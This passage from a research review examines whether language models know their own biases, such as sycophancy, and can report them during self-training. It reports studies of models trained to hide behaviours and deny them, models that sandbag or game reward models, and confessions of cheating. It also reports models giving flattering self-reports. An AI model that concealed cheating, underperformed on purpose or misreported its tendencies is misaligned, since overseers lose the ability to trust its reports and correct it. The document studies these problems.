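Reinforcement learning avoids this mismatch because the model trains on mistakes it has just made. Kumar and colleagues found that training on corrections collected in advance could leave a model poor at correcting its own new mistakes. Their 2024 method, SCoRe, instead uses reinforcement learning to train a model to revise its first attempt at a problem, and rewards it according to a reference answer. Wu and colleagues think their own results help explain why reinforcement learning has worked better, but they didn't test it on their tasks.

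Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, trained models only to judge their answers, not to improve them. In each round:

1. The model writes eight solutions to each mathematics problem.
2. A program compares the final answers with a reference answer and labels each solution right or wrong.
3. The program discards unusable solutions, along with every problem that the model got wrong all eight times. It then selects equal numbers of right and wrong solutions from a variety of problems.
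4. The model judges each selected solution and earns a reward if its verdict matches the label.

The equal numbers of right and wrong solutions matter because a model that approved everything would earn only half the maximum reward. If 90% of the solutions were right, it would earn 90%.

Chen and colleagues compared this with standard training that rewards right answers, and with a method that alternates between the two. The table gives average results on six mathematics tests for three sizes of Qwen2.5:

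| Parameters | Accuracy, trained to answer | Accuracy, trained to judge | Accuracy, alternating | Answer length in tokens, trained to answer | Answer length in tokens, trained to judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 20.2% | 21.7% | 22.7% | 1,604 | 1,227 |
| 3 billion | 28.5% | 29.5% | 29.4% | 3,273 | 1,936 |
| 7 billion | 38.9% | 38.4% | 40.3% | 4,458 | 1,152 |

Models trained only to judge answers solved problems about as well, on average, as models trained to solve them, and wrote much shorter answers. But they did worse on some tests. On one set of hard competition problems, the largest model scored 11.7% after learning to judge answers, compared with 18.1% after learning to solve problems.

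Learning to answer improved judgement much less. The smallest model judged another model's solutions correctly 45.6% of the time before training, 46.0% after learning to answer and 62.3% after learning to judge. Learning to answer lowered the middle-sized model's accuracy on this task from 59.8% to 55.2%. Developers therefore can't assume that a model whose answers have improved has also become a better grader for the next round.

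Chen and colleagues also tested whether their largest model could recover from errors in partly written solutions, and it recovered much more often than the model trained to answer. But GPT-4.1 had inserted those errors, so this test has the same weakness as Tsui's. The experiments also cover only mathematics and fairly small models.

Chen and colleagues discard the problems that a model always gets wrong, reasoning that they are beyond its current ability. Training would then cover the milder cases of a bias but skip the most entrenched ones. If the sycophantic model said "Sydney" in all eight samples, for example, the procedure would drop the question even though the model knows the answer. To keep such cases, a developer could add a right answer from another source, such as the model's own reply to the same question without the user's opinion.

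### Errors labelled as errors

Self-verification training sounds like self-training on self-rewards, but its labels come from an answer key. The methods differ in where their errors come from and in what decides that an answer is an error:

| Training method | Source of the errors | Source of the correctness signal |
|---|---|---|
| Majority-vote rewards | The model | The model's own votes |
| Self-rewarding training | The model | The model's own grades |
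| Planted errors | A program | Correct solutions written by a program |
| SCoRe | The model | Reference answers |
| Self-verification training | The model | Reference answers |

A model can learn from a wrong answer if the answer is labelled as wrong. Suppose a model usually answers "Sydney" when asked for the capital of Australia. Training it on its majority answer makes the error more probable. If its answers are instead checked against an atlas and labelled wrong, training can make the error less probable or teach the model to reject it.

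When a model labels its own errors, many of the labels may be false. The flattery-biased grader from the earlier examples passes 50% of right answers and 80% of wrong ones. If 400 of 1,000 answers are right, it rejects 200 right answers and 120 wrong ones. Nearly two-thirds of the answers it rejects are therefore right, and a model trained to fix these "errors" would learn to replace accurate answers with flattering ones. The more accurate grader, which passes 80% of right answers and 50% of wrong ones, would reject 380 answers, of which 300 would be wrong.

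## Tests of how well models know their own tendencies

A model that overlooks mistakes in its own answers might still know how often it makes them, much as someone can know they are bad with names without noticing each lapse. A model needs this kind of knowledge to correct a biased rate. But an accurate self-description doesn't prove that a model has it, since the model may only be repeating general descriptions of chat models from its training text that happen to fit it.

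Researchers can test whether a model's self-report draws on knowledge of itself or only on general knowledge of AI assistants. They can ask another model to make the same prediction, ask the same question about AI assistants in general, or change the model's behaviour and see whether its report changes too.

### Predicting a single answer

In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) had models predict features of answers they hadn't yet written. A model might see the opening of a Wikipedia sentence and predict the second character of its own continuation. In other tasks, it predicted whether its next number in a sequence would be even, or whether it would pick the more wealth-seeking of two options. The model had to answer without writing out any reasoning, and the researchers compared its prediction with what it did when given the prompt alone.

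Before training, models did about as well as someone who always guesses the most common answer. Binder and colleagues then fine-tuned each model on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour and tested it on new kinds of prompts, which raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 32.6% to 49.4%. They also trained other models on the same number of examples of that model's behaviour:

| Model being predicted | Accuracy when predicting itself | Accuracy of the other model |
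|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% (GPT-4o) |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% (Llama 3.1 70B) |

GPT-4o and Llama each predicted their own behaviour better than the other model did, so the result can't be explained by one of them being better at prediction in general. More data didn't close the gap either, as GPT-4o's accuracy at predicting Llama levelled off at about 35% after 10,000 examples.

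In a second test, Binder and colleagues changed GPT-4o's behaviour by fine-tuning it on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, without giving it any new examples of self-prediction. On prompts where its answers had changed, its predictions matched the new answers 35.4% of the time and the old ones 21.7% of the time, so its self-predictions had at least partly adjusted to the new behaviour.

Binder and colleagues suggest that the models simulate themselves. A model may work out internally what it would write and then identify the feature it was asked to predict. This would explain why the models failed to predict the sentiment of their own film reviews or the names of the main characters in their own stories, since they can't compute a long text in one step.

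Simulation of this kind requires very little self-knowledge. A model asked how it would continue a sentence can find the most likely continuation, which will tend to be the one it would write. The 2025 paper *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* raises a related objection, that one model may predict itself better than another because of differences in their training, without any introspection.

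In the test closest to the sycophantic model's problem, Llama predicted its own behaviour no better than another model did. Binder and colleagues trained Llama to predict whether hints or follow-up questions such as "Are you sure?" would sway its answers. It was right 74.5% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. GPT-4o, which had a record of Llama's behaviour, was right about Llama 76.5% of the time.

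Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Me, Myself, and π*, looked for the same advantage in models that had no training in self-prediction. Their benchmark used 796 examples of four tasks. A model had to predict

- one of the first ten words of its answer
- which side of an ethical dilemma it would choose after reasoning about it
- which of five wordings of a question had led to a given answer
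- a secret word, from ten clues written by another copy of itself.

On average, models did better on their own output than other models did (p = 0.021). Some of these tasks are weak tests of self-knowledge. Every model scored above 90% on the secret-word task, but two copies of a model can succeed at it simply because they associate the same words with each other.

The ethical dilemmas come closer to testing a tendency, because the model chooses only after a long chain of reasoning. When GPT-5.2 had to predict its eventual choice without reasoning, its predictions were much closer to that choice than its immediate answers were. But Naphade and colleagues found that the prediction prompt spread a smaller model's attention over more of the text, and they conjecture that this produced a more careful analysis. A model might then predict its eventual choice correctly by finding a better answer,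 without using any knowledge of itself.

### Describing a trait that training put in

In 2025, Betley and colleagues tested whether a model could describe a tendency it had learned only from examples. They fine-tuned models to choose risky gambles or to write code with security flaws, without describing these behaviours. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) reports that a model trained to write the flawed code could then state, "The code I write is insecure". In a third experiment, Betley and colleagues trained models to steer a conversation so that the other person would say a particular word.

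*Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) repeated all three experiments on open-weight models, using a very small change to the weights of a single layer. The models described their trait correctly in 100% of answers about risk, 85% of answers about insecure code, and, in the word game, 66% of answers for one target word and 56% for another. Adding a fixed vector to a model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text, worked about as well as fine-tuning.

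General knowledge about AI models can't explain these reports, because the reports depended on which trait the model had acquired. When Bozoukov and colleagues applied the vector for risky choices, the model described itself as writing insecure code in only about 20% of answers. When they applied the vector for insecure code, it described itself as risk-seeking in about 10%.

However, the answers to these questions could have a simpler explanation than self-knowledge. One question asks the model to say in one word whether it prefers risk or safety. A vector that makes risky options more attractive could also make the word "risk" more likely, in which case the answer would express the trait rather than report it. This may not matter for correcting a bias, as long as the answer changes when the trait does. *Consciousness with the Serial Numbers Filed Off* (2026) describes such a result from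 Vaugrante and colleagues. Models that had become broadly harmful through fine-tuning rated themselves as more harmful, and their ratings shifted again after further training realigned them.

Tendencies that a model picks up in ordinary training may be harder for it to describe than the strong, consistent traits produced by fine-tuning on a narrow set of examples. In *The Quine Test*, Babu, Yamshchikov and Shpilman (2026) had ten models write descriptions of themselves and gave these to other models as instructions. They compared the models' choices on 110 questions, such as whether a headline should use a rounded figure or the exact one. On their similarity scale, a model scores 0.979 against a second run of itself and about 0.89 against an unrelated model.

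On average, reading a model's self-description didn't bring other models' choices any closer to its own. But when a written policy had given a model its preferences, reading the self-description it wrote raised the match by 0.185, almost as much as reading the policy itself (0.198). The comparison isn't entirely fair because the model had the policy in its prompt while it wrote. The ordinary self-descriptions may still have been accurate. Descriptions based on a record of the model's actual choices didn't help other models either, so a few hundred words may be a poor way to convey so many preferences.

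### Noticing a planted thought

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested whether a model's reports depend on its internal states by adding a known concept to those states. To get a vector representing dust, for example, Lindsey recorded the model's activations as it responded to "Tell me about dust" and subtracted the average for other words. Lindsey then told the model that researchers might inject thoughts into it, and added the vector to its activations while asking whether it noticed one. To pass, the model had to report an injection and then name the concept. If it had mentioned the concept first, it could have inferred the injection from its own text.

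When Lindsey injected a vector representing a word into Claude Opus 4.1's activations, the model detected the injection and named the word in about 20% of trials at the best layer and strength. In 100 trials without an injection, it never reported one. Nothing in the prompt identified the word, so the model couldn't have named it from general knowledge about AI. Injecting the vectors also didn't make the model more likely to say yes to unrelated questions.

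Lindsey calls the ability to notice injected concepts highly unreliable. After the injection of the vector for "ocean", the model denied noticing anything and then remarked that the ocean was calm. When Lindsey asked whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, without explaining the experiment, only 2 of 50 answers suggested that it had noticed the concept. Lindsey also warns that injection puts models in a situation unlike any in normal use.

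A model could also pass the first part of the test by detecting something odd without recognising that it is internal. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) added trials with no injection, in which the prompt told the model it was obsessed with some concept. Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B, which had reproduced Lindsey's basic result, often classified these trials as injections. They couldn't separate the two even when "manipulated prompt" was one of the available answers. Singh and colleagues had no access to the Claude models Lindsey used. Their objection also concerns detecting an injection, so it doesn't explain how Opus 4.1 named the right concept.

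They also reanalysed an experiment in which a Llama model learned to predict labels that researchers had computed from its activations. For one set of labels, simple classifiers given only the input text did at least as well as the model. The model could therefore have predicted those labels from the text, without access to its own activations.

The ability to detect unusual internal states would be of little use against an ordinary bias such as sycophancy. A sycophantic model normally agrees with users, so it might not detect anything unusual in the states behind that agreement.

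### Predicting a rate across situations

To correct the sycophantic model's judgements, a developer needs to know how often it gives in and in what kinds of cases. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) used nine evaluations to test whether models know such things about themselves. Seven covered demographic bias, sycophancy, general knowledge, choosing a wrong answer that earns more points, lying under pressure, using forbidden tools, and serious misconduct such as blackmail. The other two measured how often an airline's service agent broke company policy or handed a customer over to a human. The paper tested six small or medium-sized models and three frontier models, which each ran with and without reasoning, for a total of twelve entries.

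In the sycophancy evaluation, a model answered 20 multiple-choice questions in each academic subject, and a simulated user then insisted that a different option was correct. The model also had to predict its sycophancy rate for each subject, which was the share of correct answers it abandoned. Blandfort and Pawar scored these predictions by their correlation with the measured rates across subjects. A perfect predictor would score 1, apart from measurement noise. Models that made the same prediction for every subject scored 0, including Llama 3.3 70B, which predicted that it would never give in.

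They varied how much information the model had and whom the question was about. In the control, the question was about "capable AI agents in general". These are the average correlations:

| Information available | Who predicts, and about whom | All evaluations | Sycophancy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Description of the situation | The model, about itself | +0.04 | +0.03 |
| Description of the situation | The model, about AI agents in general | +0.16 | +0.19 |
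| The model's measured rates in other cases | The model, about itself | +0.19 | +0.38 |
| The model's measured rates in other cases | An outside analyst, about the model | +0.28 | +0.37 |
| The exact test questions | The model, about itself | +0.24 | +0.37 |
| The exact test questions | The model, about AI agents in general | +0.28 | +0.43 |
| The exact test questions | Other models, about themselves | +0.35 | +0.43 |
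| Other models' measured rates | Nobody (their average is the prediction) | +0.53 | +0.67 |

The two rows that use the model's own record leave out the evaluation of serious misconduct.

More information improved the predictions, but asking the model about itself did not. When the model was given the exact questions, its answers about AI agents in general predicted its behaviour about as well as its answers about itself did. Other models' answers about themselves predicted its behaviour better than either. A model's predictions about itself also fitted other models' behaviour (+0.25) almost as well as its own (+0.27).

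The outside analyst, Claude Sonnet 4, may have done better just because it was more skilled at reading records. Blandfort and Pawar therefore had each of the six smaller models read its own record and those of the other five, and predict the rest of each. Predictions scored +0.24 on average when a model read its own record and +0.25 when it read another model's, so the records helped, but models had no advantage in reading their own.

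These results would mean little if all the models behaved alike, because there would be nothing individual to know. Blandfort and Pawar estimated how much of the variation was specific to each model with the formula

specific share = 1 − (r / c)²

Here r is the correlation between the model's rates and the average of other models' rates, and c is the highest correlation that measurement noise allows. If r is 0.6 and c is 0.9, about 56% of the reliable variation is specific to the model. This model-specific share was about 4% for general knowledge and as high as 97% for the airline agent, with sycophancy in between. So on some evaluations, the models had plenty to know about themselves. But on the airline evaluations they saw only the start of each conversation, so their predictions may have been poor partly because long interactions are hard to forecast.

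One analysis gives some evidence of self-knowledge. After accounting for other models' measured rates, self-predictions based on the exact questions still correlated with behaviour, at +0.12 overall and +0.21 for sycophancy. Blandfort and Pawar caution that the correlations could partly reflect general skill at reading the questions, and they had not specified the sycophancy result in advance.

Frontier models weren't clearly better than the smaller models at describing themselves. On the four evaluations that allowed a comparison, their self-reports scored 0.02 higher, with a confidence interval from −0.12 to +0.17, which is too wide to rule out a modest improvement. Seeing the exact questions gave frontier models no self-specific advantage.

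### The flattering shift

Models predicted less bad behaviour when asked about themselves than when asked about AI agents in general. On the six evaluations where a high rate is harmful, their predictions for themselves were 15 percentage points lower, or 9 points lower when they saw the exact questions. On general knowledge, where a high rate is good, they predicted higher rates for themselves. Blandfort and Pawar added this comparison after seeing the test results and describe it as exploratory, though they had predicted in advance that self-reports would be too low.

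An error of this size can make the correction formula leave most of the bias in place. If the sycophantic model reported its false-yes rate as 25% when the true rate was 40%, more than three-quarters of the bias would remain.

The shift need not be an attempt to look good. In a test of different wordings, 72% of answers to one version of the self-report question were exactly zero, compared with 49% when the question was about AI agents in general. Blandfort and Pawar interpret the zeros as statements of what the model would choose to do, and think the general question invites an estimate of frequency instead. Making the behaviour sound worse also increased denial. One Gemini model's average prediction for choosing wrong answers to earn points fell from 75% to zero when the prompt explained that the evaluation measured this behaviour.

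A developer might therefore get more accurate predictions by asking a model about AI agents in general. When models were shown the exact questions, their predictions of sycophancy were on average 9 points too low when they answered about themselves and 1 point too low when they answered about agents in general. But the cases are also ranked differently in the two sets of predictions, so the general predictions aren't just the self-predictions with the flattery removed.

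Some models consistently judged their own sycophancy backwards, rating themselves firmest in the subjects where they gave in most. A developer could tell that such a ranking needs reversing by measuring a few of the actual rates. In one set of comparisons, using other cases to decide whether to reverse the ranking raised the correlation for sycophancy from +0.23 to +0.35, but the same adjustment made most methods slightly worse on average across the evaluations.

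### What a bias correction can use

Blandfort and Pawar offer a hypothesis that would reconcile these results. While a model reads a prompt, its activations already contain much of what it is about to say, so it can learn to report a feature of that answer. But its activations on one prompt don't contain the rate at which it gives in across hundreds of conversations. To report that rate, the model would have to simulate many conversations and average them, or learn the rate as a fact. Fine-tuning on a behavioural record taught such facts only narrowly. The hypothesis might also explain why Llama had no advantage in predicting its own sycophancy, because even for one conversation it would have had to simulate both its first answer and its reaction to the user's challenge.

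A model's predictions of its own individual answers do little to help correct its biases, since a developer can run the model and see the answers. Binder and colleagues acknowledge that, for this reason, the tasks in their experiments have no practical use.

A model's descriptions of its trained-in traits could be more useful because they indicate the direction of a bias, which is enough to write paired prompts that expose it. The evidence that models can describe such traits comes mostly from traits that researchers trained in deliberately, and it doesn't show that a model can name a bias it absorbed from ordinary text or from users' ratings.

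Awareness of its internal states could help a model identify which individual answers are wrong, which it can't do from known error rates alone. For example, it might detect the influence of the user's opinion while producing an answer, and flag that answer. Lindsey's results fall far short of this. The best model missed about four in five planted concepts, even though the prompt told it to look for them.

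Correcting a model's rates requires predictions for each kind of case, which models were worst at making about themselves. Self-predictions based on the exact sycophancy questions accounted for about 14% of the variation between subjects (0.37²), whereas the average of other models' measured rates accounted for about 45% (0.67²). A developer who couldn't test a model in some subject would learn more from tests of similar models than from asking it, but would still need to measure the model itself to find whatever is peculiar to it.

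The models may also know more than they report. Blandfort and Pawar tried a survey technique that lets a model say how many behaviours on a list it would engage in without admitting to any particular one. The resulting predictions had an average correlation of zero with the models' behaviour, which suggests that concealment isn't the main problem. But Blandfort and Pawar can't fully distinguish ignorance from strategic misreporting, or rule out that models recognised the public evaluations and behaved differently in them.

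## Tests of whether a self-model stays true during training

If a model can't report its own error rates, its developer could measure them and train the model to report them. But this training changes the same weights that produce the model's behaviour, so the model may end up reporting the error rates it had before the training instead of its current ones.

Suppose the sycophantic model gives in to 40% of mistaken users, and its developer fine-tunes it to report that figure. If the training also makes it a little firmer, it might then give in 30% of the time while still reporting 40%. The developer could train the original model again, this time to report 30%, and repeat the process with each newly measured rate. If training it to report a rate r always leaves it giving in 20% + r/4 of the time, the gap between report and behaviour shrinks from 10 points to 2.5 and then to about 0.6, and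 the two converge on a fixed point near 26.7%. But if each point of change in the reported rate moved the behaviour by more than a point, the gap would grow.

### Training models on their own record

Blandfort and Pawar ran one round of this procedure on four models. They used yes-or-no questions from Anthropic, in 151 categories, about which behaviours a model would endorse. For each category, they measured how much more often the model endorsed a behaviour when that meant answering "yes" than when it meant answering "no". This difference varies a lot from model to model, so general knowledge of AI assistants doesn't help much in predicting it.

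Each training example showed the model a few questions of one kind and asked how many out of 100 such questions it would answer with "yes". The correct response was its own measured rate. Blandfort and Pawar then tested the models on 40 new categories and measured their behaviour again. These are the correlations between predictions and behaviour, as the paper labels them:

| Model | Before training | After training, with its new behaviour | After training, with its old behaviour | Average change in behaviour |
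|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.46 | 0.93 | 0.74 | 0.27 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.76 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.05 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.76 | 0.85 | 0.95 | 0.12 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | −0.17 | 0.72 | 0.71 | 0.04 |

All four models got better at predicting their own behaviour, but the training also changed that behaviour. Blandfort and Pawar conclude that Llama, which changed most, still partly describes the model it was before training. But as labelled, their figures show that Llama's predictions fit its new behaviour better than its old. They also say that noisy measurement lowered Llama's score on its new behaviour, which is hard to reconcile with the reported 0.93, so they may have swapped some of the numbers. Whether or not they did, at least one model's predictions fit its old behaviour better than its new.

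The gains were also narrow. On the demographic-bias evaluation from the previous section, the correlation between Gemma's self-reports and its behaviour rose by 0.41. But training had also made Gemma more typical, which made the average of other models' behaviour a better predictor of Gemma's, by 0.12. That leaves a gain of 0.29 specific to Gemma, and the other three models gained between 0.07 and 0.14. There was no consistent gain on sycophancy. The correlation rose from 0.06 to 0.29 for DeepSeek, but fell from −0.11 to −0.34 for Gemma and from zero to −0.24 for Llama.

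Learning to predict single answers didn't help models report their general tendencies either. Blandfort and Pawar trained models on 30,000 examples of the kind Binder and colleagues had used, in which a model predicts a feature of its next answer. Llama's accuracy on new examples rose from 45.8% to 73.6%, but the average correlation between its self-reports and its measured rates only rose from 0.18 to 0.19. Three other models showed a similar pattern. This fits their hypothesis that a model's activations don't contain its rate across many conversations. They suggest testing this by training a simple classifier to read the rate from the activations, but haven't done so.

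### Explanations that change with the behaviour

In *Introspective Coupling*, Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026) trained models to explain how one part of a prompt, which they call a cue, affects one answer. A typical question is how the model's answer would change if a hint were missing. They found the correct explanation by running the original model with and without the hint.

Their training minimises

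average of −log π(e|q) + λ · average of KL(π₀(y|x) ‖ π(y|x))

Here π₀ is the original model and π is the model in training. The first term trains the model to answer question q with explanation e, which always describes the original model. The second term penalizes the model for changing y, its ordinary answers to prompts x, and λ sets the size of the penalty.

They trained a separate copy of Qwen3-8B on each of three tasks:

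- multiple-choice questions with a hint, such as "Hint: A", that may sway the answer
- Reddit posts about whether someone behaved badly, with an instruction that frames the story as the user's own or as another person's
- harmful and harmless requests, with a note about the user's job that may affect whether the model refuses.

The models' behaviour drifted somewhat despite the penalty, which made a useful test possible. Suppose the original model answers "Sydney" with a hint and "Canberra" without it. The training explanation is then that removing the hint would change the answer to "Canberra". If the trained model answers "Canberra" with or without the hint, the correct explanation is that removing the hint would not change the answer, which contradicts the training explanation.

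When the old and new behaviour required different explanations, the model's explanations matched its new behaviour 79% of the time for hints, 82% for Reddit posts and 63% for refusals. Across all the hint questions, they matched the new behaviour about 88% of the time and the old behaviour 78.5%. Without the penalty, the behaviour drifted much further, and the explanations matched the old behaviour better than the new.

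To check whether the new behaviour was simply easier to explain, Guo and colleagues trained a fresh copy of Qwen on the explanations and behaviour of the model from the hint task. The copy explained that model correctly 78.5% of the time, about ten percentage points less often than the model explained itself. The skill depends on training, since the original Qwen, when given a few examples, was correct only 14–18% of the time on the three tasks.

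### Looking for shared computation

A model could give correct explanations by using the same internal computation that produces its answers. Guo and colleagues tested this with activation patching, which copies activations from one run of a model into another. They chose pairs of questions with the same hint but different answers and explanations, and replaced the activations for one question with those for the other at one layer and one word position. They then measured how far the answer and the explanation each moved towards those of the other question, from 0 (no effect) to 1 (a complete switch).

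They repeated the patching at many positions. If the answer and the explanation depend on the same computation, a patch that strongly affects one should strongly affect the other. The correlation between the two effects was 0.89 for the model trained with the penalty, 0.527 for the one trained without it, and 0.20 for the original model. The original model's low correlation suggests that the higher ones don't arise simply because every request for an explanation contains the original question.

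The explanation also has to state the answer that the model would give without the hint, and the evidence for this part is weaker. Patches affected this answer and the explanation together when they went from questions where the hint mattered to questions where it didn't, but not when they went the other way. Guo and colleagues can't explain the difference.

### What the effect depends on

Guo and colleagues' main hypothesis is that most of the training explanations must match the model's current behaviour throughout training. They tested this by rewriting the explanations at every step, so that a chosen share described the current behaviour and the rest were wrong. When at least 70% were right, the model explained its current behaviour better than its original behaviour. At 60% or below, it explained neither well. At every setting, its behaviour matched the original only about half the time,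 so staying close to the explanations matters more than staying close to the starting point.

The 70% threshold may not hold in general. In another experiment, Guo and colleagues trained Qwen on explanations of Llama 3.1 8B's behaviour. Only 53% of these explanations were correct for the original Qwen. After training, Qwen's accuracy in explaining its own behaviour fell from 88% to 69%, but it still explained its own behaviour better than Llama's. Errors that match another model's behaviour may do less harm than random ones.

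They also report evidence against their hypothesis. A higher learning rate made the behaviour drift further, which should have weakened the effect. Instead, explanations became less accurate for both the old and the new behaviour, but the advantage of the new over the old grew. The effect was also missing when they used small versions of LoRA, a method that freezes a model's weights and trains a limited number of added ones. Behaviour drifted less under LoRA, so under their hypothesis the effect should have been strong. Blandfort and Pawar also used LoRA, which may be one reason their results were less encouraging.

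The experiments most relevant to self-training are those in which the model learned other things at the same time. In one, Guo and colleagues added conversations rewritten to sound warmer, and training on these tends to increase sycophancy. The model's behaviour on the hint questions changed, and its explanations changed with it, even though all the explanations it trained on described the original model. In another, the model memorised answers to questions about invented science. It then explained the effect of a hint correctly for 90.5% of those answers, while a model that hadn't learned them did no better than chance.

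A penalty that keeps behaviour near its starting point also preserves any bias the developer wants to remove. The relabelling experiment suggests letting the behaviour change instead and repeatedly updating the explanations. The developer would then have to run each new model with and without the cue to find the correct explanations.

### A separate module for self-reports

If the self-reports come from a separate module, learning to give them can't alter the model's ordinary behaviour. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) built such a module with LoRA. They fine-tuned hundreds of copies of one base model, usually Llama 3.3 70B, giving each a known behaviour. One copy brought up tidal pools in any context, and another introduced errors when a user asked it to fix spelling.

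They then trained a single adapter across these versions to make whichever one it was attached to describe its own behaviour. Because the correct description differs between versions while the adapter stays the same, the adapter has to draw on something in the model it is attached to. A round of DPO then taught the adapter to prefer accurate descriptions to invented ones.

The adapter was tested on AuditBench, a set of 56 models trained to have hidden behaviours and to deny them. An AI agent investigated each model and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. At least one guess was right 59% of the time when the agent used the adapter, compared with 53% when it used the next-best tool. The adapter had not been trained on any of these models, and they had been trained in different ways from the models it learned from.

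A harder test used a model with 52 habits that exploit flaws in a reward model. With the adapter, the tested model admitted to 16 of the habits, compared with 2 without the adapter. But it never reported the aim behind them, which was to get high reward scores. A developer who knew only the 16 habits could train against each one and leave that aim in place.

The adapter was also much worse at reporting behaviours that the base model already had. Shenoy and colleagues tested two behaviours, and the adapter reported them in 22% and 26% of answers when a model acquired the behaviour after the adapter's training, but in 8% and 10% when the base model had it from the start. A habit such as sycophancy is usually present before self-training begins, and these tests do not show whether the adapter would detect it getting stronger.

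False reports are common as well. The adapter often describes behaviours from its training examples that the model doesn't have, especially when attached to the base model. On two models that deliberately underperform, 33% of its answers mentioned something like deliberate underperformance, but so did 15.8% of its answers on comparable models that don't underperform deliberately. The base model may contribute to these false reports. *Did you lie?* (2026) reports that Llama 3.3 70B, with no adapter, confessed to each of four AuditBench traits on 17.5–20% of the relevant questions, although nobody had trained it to have them. For two Qwen models, the figure was at most 2.5%.

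*Split Personality Training* (2026) uses a similar adapter and switches it off while the model writes its ordinary answers, so training the adapter can't change those answers. Later training of the main model could still make the adapter's reports less accurate, because each round moves the model further from the versions the adapter learned on.

### Rewarding an honest report

A model that can report its faults may not do so unless training rewards it. In December 2025, OpenAI published a method that rewards honest reports separately from answers. The model answers as usual, then writes a "confession" about whether it broke any rules or was uncertain. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI tests confessions to uncover hidden AI misbehavior*, an honest confession is rewarded even if the answer was deceptive.

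Rewarding confessions separately from task performance changes whether a model gains more by admitting or concealing that it cheated. Suppose a model cheats on a coding test and earns a reward of 1 for passing. If it would lose that reward by admitting this, it does better by concealing it. If the confession is rewarded separately, the model keeps the 1 and can earn more by admitting that it cheated.

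OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking in this way and tested it in situations designed to provoke misbehaviour, such as impossible problems that invite cheating. The Center for AI Safety's *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* reports that the trained version was much more likely to confess than the default model. It confessed "most of the time", according to an MIT Technology Review article quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Has Trained Its LLM To Confess To Bad Behavior*.

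*Spilling the Beans* (2025) uses supervised examples instead of a reward. The model sees a factual question with a right or wrong answer and learns to respond truthfully when the user asks whether that answer was correct. *Split Personality Training* notes that models trained this way also became more likely to admit hidden objectives, which the examples didn't cover.

An unreliable judge can reward a model for dishonesty. Suppose the judge decides whether an answer broke the rules, and the model's confession, which can admit or deny a violation, scores 1 if it agrees with the judge and 0 if it doesn't. If the judge recognises 70% of violations, admitting a violation scores 0.7 on average and denying it scores 0.3. If the judge recognises only 30%, denying it scores higher. This might happen with flattery if the judge is sycophantic too.

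*Honesty Is a Race* (2026) shows how much the balance of rewards can matter. A coding model with three billion parameters initially flagged 66% of faulty programs and accepted 80% of correct ones. Under some reward settings, within 30 training steps it flagged no programs, faulty or correct. Under another, it flagged 93% of faulty programs but accepted only 45% of correct ones. After either kind of training, the model's judgments would be a poor guide to which programs work.

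The Center for AI Safety warns that using a model's confessions to train away bad behaviour favours both models that behave well and admit their faults and models that behave badly and hide it. Google saw a related effect in 2026, when it accidentally penalised shortcuts in a model's written reasoning and the model took more of them without saying so. OpenAI therefore used different examples for confession training and for training the model's abilities. This protects the honesty of the confessions but limits their use in self-training, where the purpose of finding a fault is to correct it.

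### Reports that nobody rewards

A model trained to admit its failures may lose the habit during later training. In *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026) began with a small Qwen model that already admitted its failures on arithmetic puzzles. They continued with reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct solutions, and ran the same training 20 times with different random seeds. The resulting models solved between 34% and 49% of the puzzles, but admitted between 26% and 90% of their failures.

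Training hardly changed the average share of failures that the models admitted, which was 68% for the starting model and 63% afterwards. Ten of the models finished above the starting figure and ten below. The reward did not constrain this habit, so small chance differences during training determined how it changed. When Feng and colleagues restarted from one saved model halfway through training and changed only the random sampling, the final share ranged from 11% to 88%.

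A penalty for moving away from the starting model, applied only to failed answers, cut the standard deviation of this share from 0.189 to 0.089, but puzzle-solving got somewhat worse. With a larger model, the penalty cut the standard deviation by about two-thirds, and accuracy rose slightly. Rewarding the admissions directly can also work, but only while the model still makes some. In Feng and colleagues' coding experiments, rewarding admissions couldn't bring them back once they had vanished from the model's samples.

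### From one answer to a general tendency

Broad self-descriptions can also go out of date when training corrects a fault. In *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026) realigned the harmful models from the previous section, three sizes of GPT-4.1, by training them on correct answers to trivia questions. Average harmfulness, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.71 to 0.43, while the models' ratings of their own harmfulness fell from 0.62 to 0.14. The two scales aren't fully comparable, because the harmfulness score uses the worst of ten answers. But a developer who relied on the self-ratings would have thought the problem nearly solved when more than half of the measured harm remained.

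Explanations of single answers might give a more reliable estimate of a tendency. The developer could take 1,000 conversations, ask the model whether each answer would change without the user's opinion, and count the yes answers. However, as with predictions of single answers, it would be simpler to rerun the model without the opinion. The explanations would be more useful for a cue that nobody had thought to test, but Guo and colleagues' questions always name the cue. Each of their models also learned about only one kind of cue, and the researchers leave open whether broader training would generalise.

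Self-training adds a problem because the model changes every round. Suppose a developer keeps using explanations of the original model, and each round makes 10% of the still-correct ones wrong, with none becoming correct again. About 73% are still correct after three rounds, but after four only about 66% are, which is below the 70% that Guo and colleagues' model needed in the relabelling experiment. The true limit could be higher or lower, because their other results don't fit a single threshold and they didn't test explanations over repeated rounds of self-training.

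## Trials in which a model's own diagnosis directs the change

A diagnosis that will soon go out of date can still be useful if the developer acts on it before the model changes much. In several recent trials, a diagnosis determined what a model trained on next or how its weights changed. The diagnosis came from people in some trials, from a record of graded failures in others, and from the model itself in one. None of these trials shows that the diagnosis had to come from the model itself, and in most of them another model with the same information could have made it.

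### Faults that people name

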